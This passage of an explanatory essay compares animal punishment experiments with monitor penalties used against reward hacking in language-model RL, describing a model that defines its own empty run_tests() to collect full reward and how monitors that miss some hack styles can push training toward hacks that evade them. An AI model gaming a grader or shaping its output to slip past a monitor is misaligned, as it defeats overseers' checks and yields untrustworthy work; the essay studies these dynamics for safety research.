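# Whether findings on punishment in animals carry over to gradient-based reinforcement learning

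## Punishment in the laboratory and penalties in training

Operant punishment is a consequence of an act that makes the act less frequent. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly in animals, and much of their work concerns how often the punishment comes, how severe it is and how soon it follows the act. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now face a problem that looks similar. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the model writes and adjusts the model so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Some models learn to score well without doing the task. The simplest remedy is to run a monitor during training and take reward away whenever it flags such a response. No monitor catches every such response, so the model loses reward for some and keeps it for others, much like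 an animal that receives a shock for only some of its acts.

Two experiments from 2026 show the resemblance. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, trained hungry rats to press two levers for food. The levers were presented one at a time, in alternating five-minute blocks, and the first press after an interval averaging 30 seconds earned a pellet. After seven or eight days, every tenth press on one of the levers also delivered a half-second electric shock through the chamber floor. The food schedule did not change, so a single press could bring both a pellet and a shock.

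In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. A response earned 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3.0 for code that passed the tests. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would run the tests, but if the response defined its own function with that name, the grader ran that one instead. The model could therefore get the full 3.5 by defining an empty test, without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through a flaw in the task or grader without doing what the designer intended. Wong and colleagues then added monitors and subtracted a penalty from the reward of each response that a monitor flagged, while hacks that the monitor missed kept their reward.

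### Operant punishment and its schedules

Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, defined the punishment procedure as one in which a noxious stimulus is contingent on a response, but neither physical measurements nor appeals to subjective experience had made "noxious" precise. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018), in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, define punishment by its effect, so a weak shock that an animal detects but that does not reduce its responding is not a punisher. This definition does not depend on pain, so it can be applied readily to a language model. The monitor's penalty, which is subtracted from a score, counts as punishment only if hacking becomes rarer. Suppression is the fall in the act's frequency while the punishment is in force.

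The consequence also has to depend on the act. If a shock follows a tone whatever the rat does, the rat learns to fear the tone, and that fear also makes it press the lever less. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues therefore recommend adding a second lever that never brings a shock. If the rat presses only the first lever less, it has learned that pressing that lever brings the shock, because fear of the surroundings would reduce pressing on both.

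Removing something good can also punish, as when a person loses money for a wrong choice. Psychologists call this negative punishment. It differs from extinction, in which the reward stops coming whatever the animal does. The penalty in the coding task looks most like negative punishment. At its standard size of 3.0, it lowers the reward for a working hack from 3.5 to 0.5, the same reward an honest but wrong program gets if it compiles.

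A punishment schedule determines which instances of an act are punished. Under continuous punishment, every instance is punished. Church describes a 1944 experiment in which, for ten minutes, a shock followed each lever press. Under intermittent punishment, only some instances are punished, as with Tan and colleagues' rats.

Ratio schedules punish after a certain number of acts. Azrin, Holz and Hake (1963), in *Fixed-ratio punishment*, punished every nth response while food continued to arrive. The number can also vary at random. In *Sex differences in reward- and punishment-guided actions*, every nose-poke into a port earned a rat a sugar pellet, and the chance of an accompanying shock rose from 0 to 6 to 10 percent over three blocks of 30 trials. Interval schedules punish the first act after a period of time. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, presses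 on one lever produced a signal that ended in a shock, but only about once a minute, however fast the rat pressed.

Ratio and interval schedules differ in how much punishment an additional act brings. A rat that doubles its pressing under a ratio schedule doubles its shocks, whereas under an interval schedule most of the extra presses go unpunished. A monitor that examines every response and flags a steady share of the hacks works like a random ratio schedule. A developer who can run only a fixed number of checks gets something closer to an interval schedule. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same coding task, includes a design of this kind. At each step, the model answers 16 problems 16 times each, and an expensive but reliable checker examines the passing answers to eight problems picked at random from those with at least one pass. Once hacks have spread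 to all 16 problems, about half of the hacks go unchecked.

### How a penalty enters the update

A policy is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) uses π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the network's weights, written θ, set the probabilities. The return is the total reward from one episode, often with later rewards discounted. In the coding task, an episode is a single response. Training aims for a high expected return, which is the average return over everything the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each output is.

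Nobody can compute that average over all possible programs, so the trainer estimates from samples which way to move the weights. The model writes N responses. The grader gives response i a reward rᵢ, and the monitor either flags it (dᵢ = 1) or does not (dᵢ = 0). The trainer subtracts the penalty C from each flagged response, compares the result with a baseline b, such as the average score, and changes the weights:

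Δθ ∝ (1/N) Σᵢ [ (rᵢ − C·dᵢ) − b ] ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the problem and yᵢ is the response. The factor on the right is the direction that moves the weights to make that response more likely. The term in square brackets is the advantage, which sets the size and sign of the update. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. This is the standard policy-gradient update that Jensen derives, except for the added term C·dᵢ, which is the only way the penalty affects the weights.

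Suppose the model writes four responses to one problem, and the penalty C is 3.0. A correct program scores 3.5, an honest failure that compiles scores 0.5, a flagged hack scores 0.5 after the penalty, and a missed hack scores 3.5. The average is 2.0. The update makes the correct program and the missed hack more likely, with an advantage of +1.5 each, and the honest failure and the flagged hack less likely, with an advantage of −1.5 each. If the two hacks are nearly the same text, their effects on the probability of hacking roughly cancel. GRPO, the algorithm used in both language-model studies, also takes its baseline from a group of responses to one problem, and it usually rescales the scores too.

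Three quantities describe the incentive to misbehave:

- g is the extra reward that misbehavior earns over honest work when nobody detects it.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that a given instance brings a flag and a penalty.
- C is the penalty on detection.

The average penalty for an instance of misbehavior is therefore pC. In Wong and colleagues' figures, the model solves about 35 percent of the problems it attempts honestly around the time hacking breaks out, so an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.5 plus 35 percent of 3.0, or 1.55. A working hack receives 3.5, so g is 1.95.

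The value of p depends partly on the detection threshold the developer chooses. One of the monitors was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. On held-out responses, its standard threshold flagged 51 percent of hacks and about 10 percent of other responses. A stricter threshold lowered p to 13 percent with almost no false alarms, and a looser one raised it to 88 percent but also flagged 40 percent of the responses that were not hacks. False alarms matter because they lower the reward for those responses too.

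Li and colleagues test two values of C. When C is 3.0, a hack that fails the expensive check gets the same reward as an ordinary failure. When C is 6.0, it gets −2.5, which is as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for a pass is above it.

### The rat and the model side by side

| | Rat at the lever | Language model on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| What delivers the consequence | Equipment that counts presses | A classifier or a second language model, either of which can be wrong |
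| What changes in the learner | Activity and connections in the brain | Numerical weights, through the update above |
| Experience under punishment | Six or more daily sessions of 40 minutes, half of that time at the punished lever | 400 updates of 256 responses each, or 102,400 responses |
| After training | Learning continues | The weights stay as they are |
| Feeling | Pain, and often fear | The update requires none |

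The three symbols apply only loosely to rats. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, p is one in ten, g is the food that pressing brings, and C is how aversive a shock of 0.4 or 0.5 milliamperes is to the rat. An experimenter can set the current exactly without knowing how many pellets the shock outweighs. In training, g and C are both amounts of reward. The developer sets C directly and can work out g from the reward rules and the share of problems that the model solves honestly.

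The comparison between brain and algorithm has some scientific basis. Jensen recounts how recordings suggested that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, much as the advantage compares a score with a baseline. Later work has complicated that account. Tan and colleagues recorded from the same region and also measured the inhibitory signals that reach it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, used the same every-tenth-press design to study the amygdala, which is also involved in fear. So a shock acts on several systems in a rat, and these may not together behave like a policy gradient.

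The number of trials differs greatly, but their arrangement may matter more. A rat presses in sequence and can remember the last shock when it presses again. If every tenth press brings a shock, the nine presses after each shock are safe, and a rat could in principle learn this. The language model writes 256 responses before its weights change, and it writes each one without access to the others or their penalties. A closer animal equivalent would be 256 identical rats that each press once, after which the experimenter somehow combines what they learned.

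Animals and trained models also differ in how they learn after training. Tan and colleagues finished with a choice test in which both levers were available and neither brought shocks. Rats keep learning during such a test, because each press shows that the shocks have stopped. Wong and colleagues test their trained models on 238 separate problems without changing the models' weights. A network with fixed weights can still adjust to what happens within an episode, as Jensen demonstrates with a small network that repeatedly chooses between two uncertain payoffs. For a language model, "the punishment stops" can mean that the developer either continues training without the monitor or releases the model and trains it no further.

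Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues describe a popular account of punishment in which shocks, losses and other punishers all engage an aversive motivational system that suppresses the animal's drive for reward. The gradient update has no counterpart to this system. Whether language models have experiences is a separate question, and the answer would not change how the update is calculated.

### Random and systematic misses

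Two monitors with the same p can miss different kinds of hacks. Some monitors miss hacks at random, regardless of what the agent did. Wong and colleagues created such monitors by randomly flipping a share of the correct labels, which gave accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 percent. No feature distinguishes the hacks these monitors miss from the ones they flag, so the update can amplify only hacking itself.

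Systematic misses depend on how the agent misbehaved. If a monitor flags bare hacks but passes those that come with a confident explanation, p is low for one style of hack and high for the other. The update raises the probability of the whole missed response, including the explanation, so training can move the model toward the style that the monitor passes while the hacking continues. A rat in a standard chamber cannot avoid punishment this way, because every press counts toward the tenth, however the rat performs it. Li and colleagues assume in their analysis that the errors of their expensive checker do not depend on the policy, which rules out this kind of drift.

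### What would make a finding transfer

A finding about punished animals can hold for a trained model if it depends only on incentives that both learners respond to, but it can fail to hold if it depends on a mechanism that only the animal has. Intermittent punishment suppresses behavior less than continuous punishment, and either incentives or animal-specific mechanisms could explain this. A shock on every tenth press delivers a tenth as much shock per press as a shock on every press, so any learner that follows average consequences should press more. But a rat might also press more because it remembers that the presses just after a shock are safe, or because it gets used to mild shocks, and neither reason has an obvious counterpart in the gradient update. Algorithms also have mechanisms that rats lack, such as GRPO's rescaling of scores. One way to separate the effects of incentives from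 those of other mechanisms is to vary the probability of a penalty, p, while adjusting its size, C, to keep the average penalty pC constant. If rare, heavy penalties and frequent, light ones then suppress an act equally, the average penalty is enough to explain the suppression. Otherwise, something in the learner besides the incentive also affects it.

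## Experiments on how often, how severe and how soon punishment comes

### How often

In the best-known experiment on punishment frequency, Azrin and colleagues let pigeons peck a key for food, which came with the first peck after an unpredictable wait. While the food continued, every nth peck also brought an electric shock, with n ranging from 1 to 1,000. The rarer the shocks, the more slowly pecking declined and the more of it remained in the end.

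At first the birds pecked slowly after each shock and sped up as the next one approached. Later they pecked at a steady, reduced rate. This timing suggests that they had not simply learned to peck during the safe period after each shock.

Incentives explain the result more easily. Food depended mostly on the passage of time, so a pigeon that pecked half as often lost little food and received half as many shocks. The less often pecks were shocked, the fewer shocks the pigeon could avoid by slowing down. Azrin and colleagues also changed the chance that a peck would bring a shock and the average amount of shock per peck together, so their results cannot show which mattered.

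The reward for the punished act also matters. In *Reward-punishment relationships* (1969), Beecroft, Kruger and Fisher varied the frequency of both food and shock. They trained 64 hungry rats for three days to press a bar for pellets. On the fourth day, each rat earned ten more pellets and then moved to a new combination of schedules. A one-second shock followed every press, every fourth press, every 16th press or none, and pellets came for every press, every second press, every fourth press or not at all. The test ended when a rat had gone 1,000 seconds without pressing. The table gives each group's average number of presses before that point.

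| Shock | Pellet for every press | Every second press | Every fourth press | No pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every press | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Every fourth press | 14 | 15 | 11 | 22 |
| Every 16th press | 102 | 168 | 177 | 48 |
| None | 234 | 397 | 920 | 234 |

Rats that are shocked on fewer of their presses have to press more to receive the same number of shocks, so it is fairer to compare how many shocks they received before quitting. With a shock on every press or every fourth press, the groups quit after three to five shocks on average, whatever the food schedule. With a shock on every 16th press, they quit after six to eleven shocks if food was still coming, but after only three if it was not. Beecroft and colleagues concluded that intermittent punishment may suppress behavior less than continuous punishment only while the behavior is still rewarded.

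That fits a learner that weighs punishment against reward. A rat that received a pellet for every press and a shock for every 16th got 16 pellets per shock, while a rat without pellets got only the shocks. In the coding task, a hack that the monitor misses still earns its full reward, so the columns with pellets are the closer comparison. The averages are rough, because each combination had only four rats and a single test session. Individual rats that were shocked on every 16th press and could still get food made anywhere from 32 to 373 presses.

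Clinicians have a practical reason to punish a behavior only some of the time, since punishing every instance takes a caregiver's constant attention. Lerman, Iwata and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of intermittent punishment on self-injurious behavior*, tested intermittent punishment with four people who had intellectual disabilities and injured themselves. Therapists first responded to every instance with time-out or brief restraint, which suppressed the behavior. They then punished the behavior less and less often, until only the first instance after an interval of 120 to 300 seconds had a consequence. Self-injury stayed low in two people but not in the other two.

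So continuous punishment can sometimes suppress a behavior, and a much thinner schedule can then keep it suppressed, but four cases are too few to show how often this happens. Therapists also use punishment when they cannot identify or control what rewards the behavior. The size of that reward may have differed between the four people, and nobody could measure it.

### Ratio and interval punishment

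An experimenter could separate the effect of the number of shocks from the effect of the rule that delivers them by giving two groups the same number of shocks under different rules. The obvious way is to pair the animals, so that whenever one animal's press produces a shock, its partner is shocked too, whatever the partner is doing. Church pointed out a flaw in this method. Suppose the rule makes no difference, but some rats are more sensitive to shock than others. If the partner is more sensitive, it stops pressing first, and the other rat stops a few presses later. If the rat that controls the shocks is more sensitive, it stops first and the shocks end for both, so its partner can go on pressing indefinitely. On average the partners then press more, which makes the rule appear to matter.

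Matching ratio and interval punishment by total shocks would also work poorly, because an interval schedule punishes a larger share of presses as the animal slows. Once a rat's presses are further apart than the interval, every press brings a shock, as in continuous punishment. If two groups received the same number of shocks but one pressed a fifth as often, each press in that group would be five times as likely to bring a shock.

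Kaufman (1966), in *Intermittent punishment of responding maintained by variable ratio reinforcement*, tested interval punishment on five female college students in daily sessions where the reward depended on how many responses they made. Kaufman first found shocks strong enough to stop a student completely when they followed every response. When the same shocks came on an interval schedule, with average intervals from 15 to 0.8 seconds, they had no effect on three students. Only one student slowed down partially, while the others either carried on as before or stopped.

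Kaufman explained this by how little a student gains from slowing down. A student who responds twice a second, and is shocked for the first response after an average of 15 seconds, receives about four shocks a minute. If she responds half as often, she still receives almost four, but she loses half her reward. Slowing down is therefore worse than either continuing at the full rate or stopping, and an algorithm that maximized expected return would avoid intermediate rates for the same reason. The explanation works less well for the shortest interval, which averaged 0.8 seconds, because halving the same response rate would cut the shocks by roughly a quarter, giving the student some benefit from slowing down.

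Five students are too few to establish how common each outcome is. The pigeons faced the opposite arrangement, in which food depended on elapsed time and shocks on the number of responses. Each further drop in their response rate left them better off, so one would expect partial suppression.

### How severe

Stronger shocks suppress behavior more. Church describes a 1962 experiment by Karsh, who trained rats to run down an eight-foot alley for food over 75 trials. For the next 40 days each rat made one run a day and found both food and a shock at the end. Rats given 75 volts ran much like rats given no shock. Those given 150 volts slowed down but kept running, and those given 300 or 600 volts stopped within a few trials. In experiments by Azrin and others with pigeons, shocks of 10 volts had no visible effect on pecking, shocks of 80 volts reduced it, and slightly longer shocks of 130 volts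 ended it.

Church distinguishes two results between no effect and complete suppression. A fairly mild shock may suppress the behavior for a while, but the behavior then recovers completely even though the shocks continue. A somewhat stronger shock causes a lasting but partial reduction. Researchers can easily mistake the temporary effect for the lasting one in a short experiment. Very strong shocks cause a different problem, because an animal that quits after three or four of them has had little chance to respond to the schedule.

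Researchers in criminal justice have also asked how far such results apply outside the laboratory, a question that resembles the one about trained models. *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment* (Moffitt, 1982) examined whether principles from punishment experiments could guide the treatment of young offenders. A review by Azrin and Holz found that stronger punishment suppressed behavior more in every laboratory study of intensity. Studies of offenders had mixed results. In one that randomly assigned young people to treatments, those the police counseled and released were rearrested 25 percent less often over 27 months than those they sent to court. Two other studies found less reoffending after more severe sanctions.

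Moffitt also reports objections that the legal scholars Zimring and Hawkins raised in 1973. Almost all the experiments used electric shock, and they punished one simple act many times within a short period. A court may punish a person once, months after the act, to deter them from a whole class of crimes. Reinforcement learning is closer to the laboratory experiments in this respect, because a model produces thousands of similar responses and the trainer scores every one. The reliance on shock is still a problem, because there is no natural way to convert a penalty subtracted from a score into volts.

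### Rare and severe against frequent and mild

An experimenter who uses points instead of shocks can change how often a penalty comes while holding the average penalty constant. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023), Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues did this with Australian psychology students, who played an online game in which they earned points by clicking on two planets. Each click started a two-second trade that paid 100 points half the time. High scorers could win money.

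After two three-minute rounds, pirates entered the game. In the standard version, a click on one planet had a 20 percent chance of bringing a pirate ship, which attacked six seconds later and took 20 percent of the player's points. A click on the other planet was just as likely to bring a different ship, which did nothing. Players could sometimes exchange 50 points for a shield, but the surest way to keep their points was to stop clicking on the first planet.

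Participants played three rounds like this without being told what brought the pirates. The researchers then told them which planet was responsible, tested them on it until they answered correctly, and had them play a final round. The researchers measured suppression as the share of clicks on the punished planet, with 50 percent meaning no preference.

A trade with the punished planet earned 50 points on average, so g was 50. The penalty C was 20 percent of the player's total and its probability p was 20 percent, so the average penalty pC was 4 percent of the total. Trading with that planet was therefore worthwhile only while the player had fewer than 1,250 points.

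The second of the three experiments changed only p. A click on the punished planet brought a ship 10, 20 or 40 percent of the time, depending on the group, and each attack still took 20 percent of the points. Among 143 players, those with the 40 percent chance avoided the planet more than either of the other groups. The result is ambiguous in the same way as the pigeon experiment's, because the average penalty per click also rose, from 2 to 8 percent of the points.

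The third experiment removed most of that ambiguity. One group of 41 players faced a 10 percent chance of losing 40 percent of their points, and another group of 53 faced a 40 percent chance of losing 10 percent, so pC was 4 percent for both. The players who faced the frequent, mild penalty avoided the punished planet more.

The average loss per click was not perfectly matched between the groups. Only one ship could be on the screen at a time, so a click during an encounter could not bring another. Ships appeared more often in the group with the 40 percent chance, so more of its clicks fell during encounters, and its average loss per click was somewhat lower than the stated chances imply. A learner that followed average losses alone would have avoided the planet less in that group, so the mismatch strengthens the result.

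To find out why people differed, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues sorted them by their clicks in the last round before the explanation and the round after it. An automatic procedure found the same three groups in each experiment, and together they account for all 404 players:

- 104 "sensitive" players had learned from experience to avoid the punished planet.
- 191 "unaware" players clicked on both planets until they heard the explanation, and then avoided the punished one about as well as the sensitive players did.
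- 109 "compulsive" players went on clicking on it even after the explanation. The name describes what they did and implies nothing about the cause.

About three-quarters of the players had not learned from experience to avoid the punished planet. They clicked as fast as the others, and using a single planet would have taken less effort, so carelessness does not explain their choices. They disliked the attacks as much as the others did and knew which ship caused them, but they had not linked their own clicks to that ship. The sensitive players had worked out the link, while the rest tended to blame the wrong planet or both planets. Earlier experiments from the same laboratory had also traced insensitivity to punishment to mistaken beliefs about its cause.

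The explanation corrected the unaware players' beliefs but was less effective with the compulsive players, many of whom still blamed the safe planet. Others in the compulsive group accepted the explanation and came to value the planets accordingly, but clicked much as before. Players who were rarely punished were more likely to end up in the compulsive group, including in the third experiment, where their losses were severe. The researchers call this a punishment trap, in which a weak link between an action and its penalty is hard to discover and people are also less ready to believe in it when told about it.

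The researchers could not establish why compulsive players didn't change their behaviour after the explanation. In the last round before it, compulsive players in the standard version gained 272 points on average, while unaware players lost 315, so perhaps the compulsive players saw less reason to change. But this difference explained only about 5 percent of the variation between the two groups, and personality questionnaires explained none of it reliably. The researchers also suggest that some players may have discounted the explanation because it contradicted what they already believed.

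The researchers report that frequency no longer affected avoidance once they took the three groups into account, which suggests that frequency affected avoidance by influencing which group a person ended up in. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had formed the groups from the same clicks that the analysis tried to explain. The main comparison does not depend on the groups and uses random assignment. Its main weakness is that the researchers excluded 371 of the 775 people who took part in the three experiments, for answering questions too quickly or slowly or for failing attention checks. Most of those excluded were probably inattentive.

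The average penalty did not determine the amount of suppression in these players. The reason seems to be that they had to learn what caused the penalty, and had only nine minutes of play to do so before the explanation. A 10 percent chance gives a player fewer attacks to learn from than a 40 percent chance, which would slow almost any learner that has to estimate a probability from its own experience. The experiment cannot show whether the difference would have lasted through many hours of play, or whether it would have appeared in people who knew the odds from the start.

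### How soon

Punishment generally suppresses an act less the later it comes, which psychologists call the delay-of-punishment gradient. Church describes a 1959 experiment in which Kamin taught rats to avoid a shock by crossing to the other half of a box within ten seconds of a signal. Once a rat had done so 11 times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule, and crossing now brought a shock after 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds. The longer the delay, the more often the rats crossed before they stopped. Even the rats with a 40-second delay crossed much less than rats that received no shocks, which Kamin attributed to the general emotional effect of being shocked.

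Mowrer and Ullman had found something similar in 1945 at shorter delays. Their rats had to wait for a three-second buzzer to end before they ate, and a rat that ate too early received a shock 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer began. The later the shock came, the less often the rats waited. Church lists one maze study that found this effect of delay and another that did not.

Much of the decline in effectiveness seems to happen within the first few seconds of delay. A later review by Church, which Moffitt summarizes, found that effectiveness fell rapidly as the delay grew from zero to five seconds. According to a review by Azrin, delayed punishment suppressed behavior as well as immediate punishment did during the first hour of an experiment. After that, the behavior recovered under delayed punishment, often completely, while immediate punishment continued to suppress it.

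A delayed penalty may fail to deter an animal because the animal does not connect it with the act, or because it gives a later penalty less weight. In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, rats chose between a safe lever and a lever that brought a larger reward and a shock. They chose the punished lever more often the longer the shock was delayed. Yet they moved around less during the delay after pressing it than after pressing the safe lever, which suggests that they expected the shock. These rats had apparently connected the shock with the lever but gave it less weight when it came later.

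Animals also differ in how strongly they discount delayed punishment. The rats in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* tolerated stronger shocks when the shock was delayed after the reward. They fell into two populations: some withstood immediate punishment well and discounted delayed punishment heavily, while the others were sensitive to both. The more resistant rats were neither more motivated to get the reward nor less sensitive to pain.

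In their first experiment, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues gave 167 players the standard version of the game, with a delay of 0, 1.5 or 3 seconds between a click on the punished planet and the arrival of the pirate ship. The delay, however, made no detectable difference to how much the players avoided the planet, or to how many of them were sensitive, unaware or compulsive. This seems surprising, because the players clicked about once every 1.3 seconds. A three-second delay therefore left time for a couple of other clicks before the ship appeared, which might have led them to blame the wrong planet more often.

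The design makes this weak evidence against a gradient. The attack always came six seconds after the ship appeared, so players lost their points about 6, 7.5 or 9 seconds after the click. In animals, punishment loses effectiveness fastest over the first five seconds of delay, and all three groups lost their points later than that. The ship also warned every group of the attack, so players who had learned what it meant could treat its arrival as the punishment. Finally, players had only nine minutes of play before the explanation, while in Azrin's review it took an hour for the effects of immediate and delayed punishment to differ. The result does suggest that a small delay before a clear warning matters little to people in a short task.

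Experiments with children have found that delay weakens punishment for people too, but people, unlike rats, can use language to counter this. *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers* (Meindl and Casey, 2012) reviews laboratory and clinical research on how to make delayed punishment work better. Moffitt describes a method that the psychologist Aronfreed proposed, in which the adult describes the original act when punishing the child, so that the child connects the two. Announcing the punishment when the child is about to act can also strengthen its effect.

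Without help of this kind, a late penalty may suppress whatever came just before it. Moffitt gives the example of a boy who steals a car, enjoys the drive, takes a busy street where the police stop him, cooperates with the officer and is then fined. If only timing counted, the boy would be as likely as ever to steal another car, because the fun followed the theft at once, but less likely to drive it down a busy street or cooperate with the police, because the fine came soon after he did both.

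## Experiments on persistence, recovery and warning signals

Most experiments on the frequency, severity and delay of punishment measure behavior while the schedule stays the same. Other experiments change the schedule partway through, end the punishment, or move the animal to a different place. Developers make similar changes when they replace a monitor during training, or release a model and stop penalizing it.

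### Persistence after intermittent punishment

Animals shocked for only some of their responses during training often persist longer when conditions get worse. In 1964 Brown and Wagner trained three groups of rats to approach food. One group sometimes received a shock along with the food, another sometimes found no food, and a control group always found food and never received a shock. In the test, either every approach brought a shock or the food stopped coming. Haddad (1976), in *Specific and Nonspecific Transfer*, reports that the rats shocked occasionally in training outlasted the controls in both tests. Compared with the rats that had sometimes found no food, they persisted longer under continuous punishment but gave up sooner when the food stopped. In two experiments published in 1966, Banks likewise found that intermittent punishment made rats more resistant to later punishment.

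Experience with shock may also make rats persist when food stops, but this is less certain. Haddad cites a 1969 experiment by Banks and Torney in which intermittently punished rats were no more persistent than controls during extinction.

Linden (1976), in *The effect of intensity and frequency of intermittent punishment in acquisition*, found that the effect of intermittent punishment depends on both the strength and the frequency of the shocks. In the experiment, 84 hungry rats ran down a short alley to a food pellet six times a day. After four days, some rats also received a tenth-of-a-second shock, of either 150 or 175 volts, just after they picked up the pellet on two, three or four of the six daily runs. This continued for ten days, and then all the rats had ten days with neither food nor shock.

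During training, most punished groups slowed at first but were back to their old speed by the fourth day of shocks. Only the rats given four 175-volt shocks a day took longer, until about the ninth day. In extinction, every punished group kept running longer than the 12 control rats, which had received food on every run and no shocks. The table shows each punished group's rank for persistence among all ten groups in the experiment, where 1 is the most persistent.

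| Shock | 2 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs | 4 of 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 volts | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 175 volts | 5 | 8 | 9 |

The controls ranked tenth, and rats that had found no pellet on some runs took the remaining places. Psychologists have studied this version of the effect much more often. The groups ranked seventh to ninth did not differ reliably. Persistence was greatest with three shocks a day at the weaker intensity and two a day at the stronger. In an earlier experiment by Linden, a 125-volt shock neither slowed the rats during training nor made them more persistent afterward.

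All the rats in a given test faced the same conditions, so incentives during the test cannot explain these differences. The rats differed only in their history, and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what they had learned.

The simplest is habituation, in which an animal reacts less to shocks as it receives more of them. Chen and Amsel (1977), in *Prolonged, unsignaled, inescapable shocks increase persistence in subsequent appetitive instrumental learning*, tested whether shocks could have this effect outside the task. For six days, 20 rats received 72 shocks a day in a separate cage, whatever they did, while another 20 received none. The shocked rats defecated less and less during the sessions, and by the end they were easier to handle than the others. All 40 then learned to run down an alley for food. Once the food stopped, the shocked rats left the starting box faster than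 the unshocked rats if they had previously received food on every run. The shocks made no reliable difference among rats that had received food on only half their runs.

In two further experiments, Chen and Amsel gave the shocks after the rats had learned to run. The shocked rats again kept running longer, both when the food stopped and when the test also included shocks for running.

These results weaken the conflict-resolution explanation, in which a rat that meets food and shock in the same place learns to settle the conflict between approaching and retreating by approaching. Chen and Amsel's rats never faced this conflict before the test, yet many became more persistent. Conflict resolution may still have contributed in Brown and Wagner's experiment, where food and shock came together.

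Amsel's own theory relies on counterconditioning, which means attaching a new response to a stimulus that used to provoke a different one. In the alley, this would happen in stages:

1. The first shocks make the rat afraid as it approaches the food, and it slows down.
2. The rat is hungry and the shocks are moderate, so it eventually runs despite the fear.
3. It finds food, which rewards running while afraid, and the feeling of fear becomes a cue to run.
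4. When every run later brings a shock, or the food stops, the rat feels fear or a similar frustration. It has learned to keep running in that state.

Chen and Amsel regarded habituation itself as a form of this process, in which an animal's ordinary activity becomes attached to the signs of shock. That makes the two explanations hard to separate by experiment.

Linden used counterconditioning to explain the rankings in the table. Learning to run while afraid should help a rat most when the frustration of finding no food feels about as bad as the fear did. Three moderate shocks a day may have come closest to this match, whereas stronger or more frequent shocks produced too much fear. The theory predicted that shock strength and frequency would interact, but not which combination would work best, and the running speeds were a poor measure of fear. Haddad makes a related objection to Amsel's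 theory, which allows persistence to carry over from one unpleasant event to another only if the two involve overlapping systems. Because the theory does not specify which systems overlap, it can accommodate either result.

In Capaldi's rival theory, a rat that received a shock on its last run remembers the shock as it starts the next one. If that run brings food without a shock, the memory becomes a cue to run. Punishment on more runs should then produce more persistence, because the rat runs with that memory more often or has longer strings of shocks to remember. Linden's most frequently punished rats were not the most persistent, which counts against this prediction, though the experiment was not designed to test it. Haddad, who favored a version of Capaldi's theory, cites other studies in which the order of punished and rewarded runs affected persistence.

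In Haddad's own experiment, some rats experienced a mixture of missing food, delayed food and shocks during training. They stopped running sooner in extinction than rats that had experienced only missing food, although both groups had the same number of unpleasant events followed by reward. This suggests that persistence is greatest when the difficulty in the test resembles the one in training, a pattern also found in Brown and Wagner's experiment.

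Linden also considered whether the rats had learned that they could do nothing about unpleasant events and so kept running into them. If so, the rats given the most frequent and strongest shocks should have persisted longest, but they were the least persistent of the punished groups.

All the detailed explanations depend on something from earlier punishment being present when the animal next acts. In Capaldi's explanation it is a memory of recent outcomes, and in Amsel's it is an emotional response, or at least some internal state that shocks can produce. The habituation explanation depends on a reaction to shock that fades with repetition. In the coding task, the model has no memory of the last penalty that could act as a cue, and the penalty does not shrink with repetition.

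### Recovery when punishment ends

In 1944 the psychologist William Estes published experiments that shaped the later debate about whether punishment has lasting effects. *Outline of a Theory of Punishment* (Estes, 1967) describes the puzzle they began with. Rats that had pressed a bar for food pressed less from one session to the next once the food stopped, and their pressing fell faster if shocks also followed the presses. When the shocks ended, the rats began to press more again, although they still received no food. This was puzzling because the faster decline had made punishment look like a stronger form of extinction.

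In one experiment, rats were trained in sessions where a press could earn food every four minutes. A control group and one punished group had one hour of this training, and a second punished group had five. Food then stopped for all three groups, and for 40 minutes every press by the punished rats brought a shock. Over the next four days, the rats had an hour a day with neither food nor shock. The controls' pressing declined steadily. The punished rats with one hour of training recovered until they pressed about as often as the controls, and those with five hours came to press more often than the controls.

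The extra four hours of training could explain the difference in the second result, since the controls had received only one hour. The recovery is stronger evidence. If the shocks had weakened the habit in the same way that missing food does, pressing should have kept falling after the shocks ended.

Estes concluded that the shocks had made the rats afraid of the box and the bar, and that fear suppressed the pressing without erasing what they had learned about food. A second experiment supported this. For ten minutes, every press brought a shock and no food. One group of rats then spent two hours in the box with the bar removed, while the other group stayed out of the box. When the bar was returned, the first group recovered much faster, even though neither group had been able to learn that pressing was now safe. Apparently their fear of the box had faded while they were in it.

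Azrin and Holz suggested in 1966 that the shock had also acted as a signal that food had stopped, because Estes's rats had never received shocks while food was available. Once the shocks ended, conditions again resembled those in which pressing had produced food. Estes had considered a similar idea, that the end of the shocks made the box more like it had been in training. He rejected it because it implied more recovery after severe punishment, and the results showed the opposite.

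*Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) tested the signal explanation with three groups of rats. Food was available in the first phase but not in the next three.

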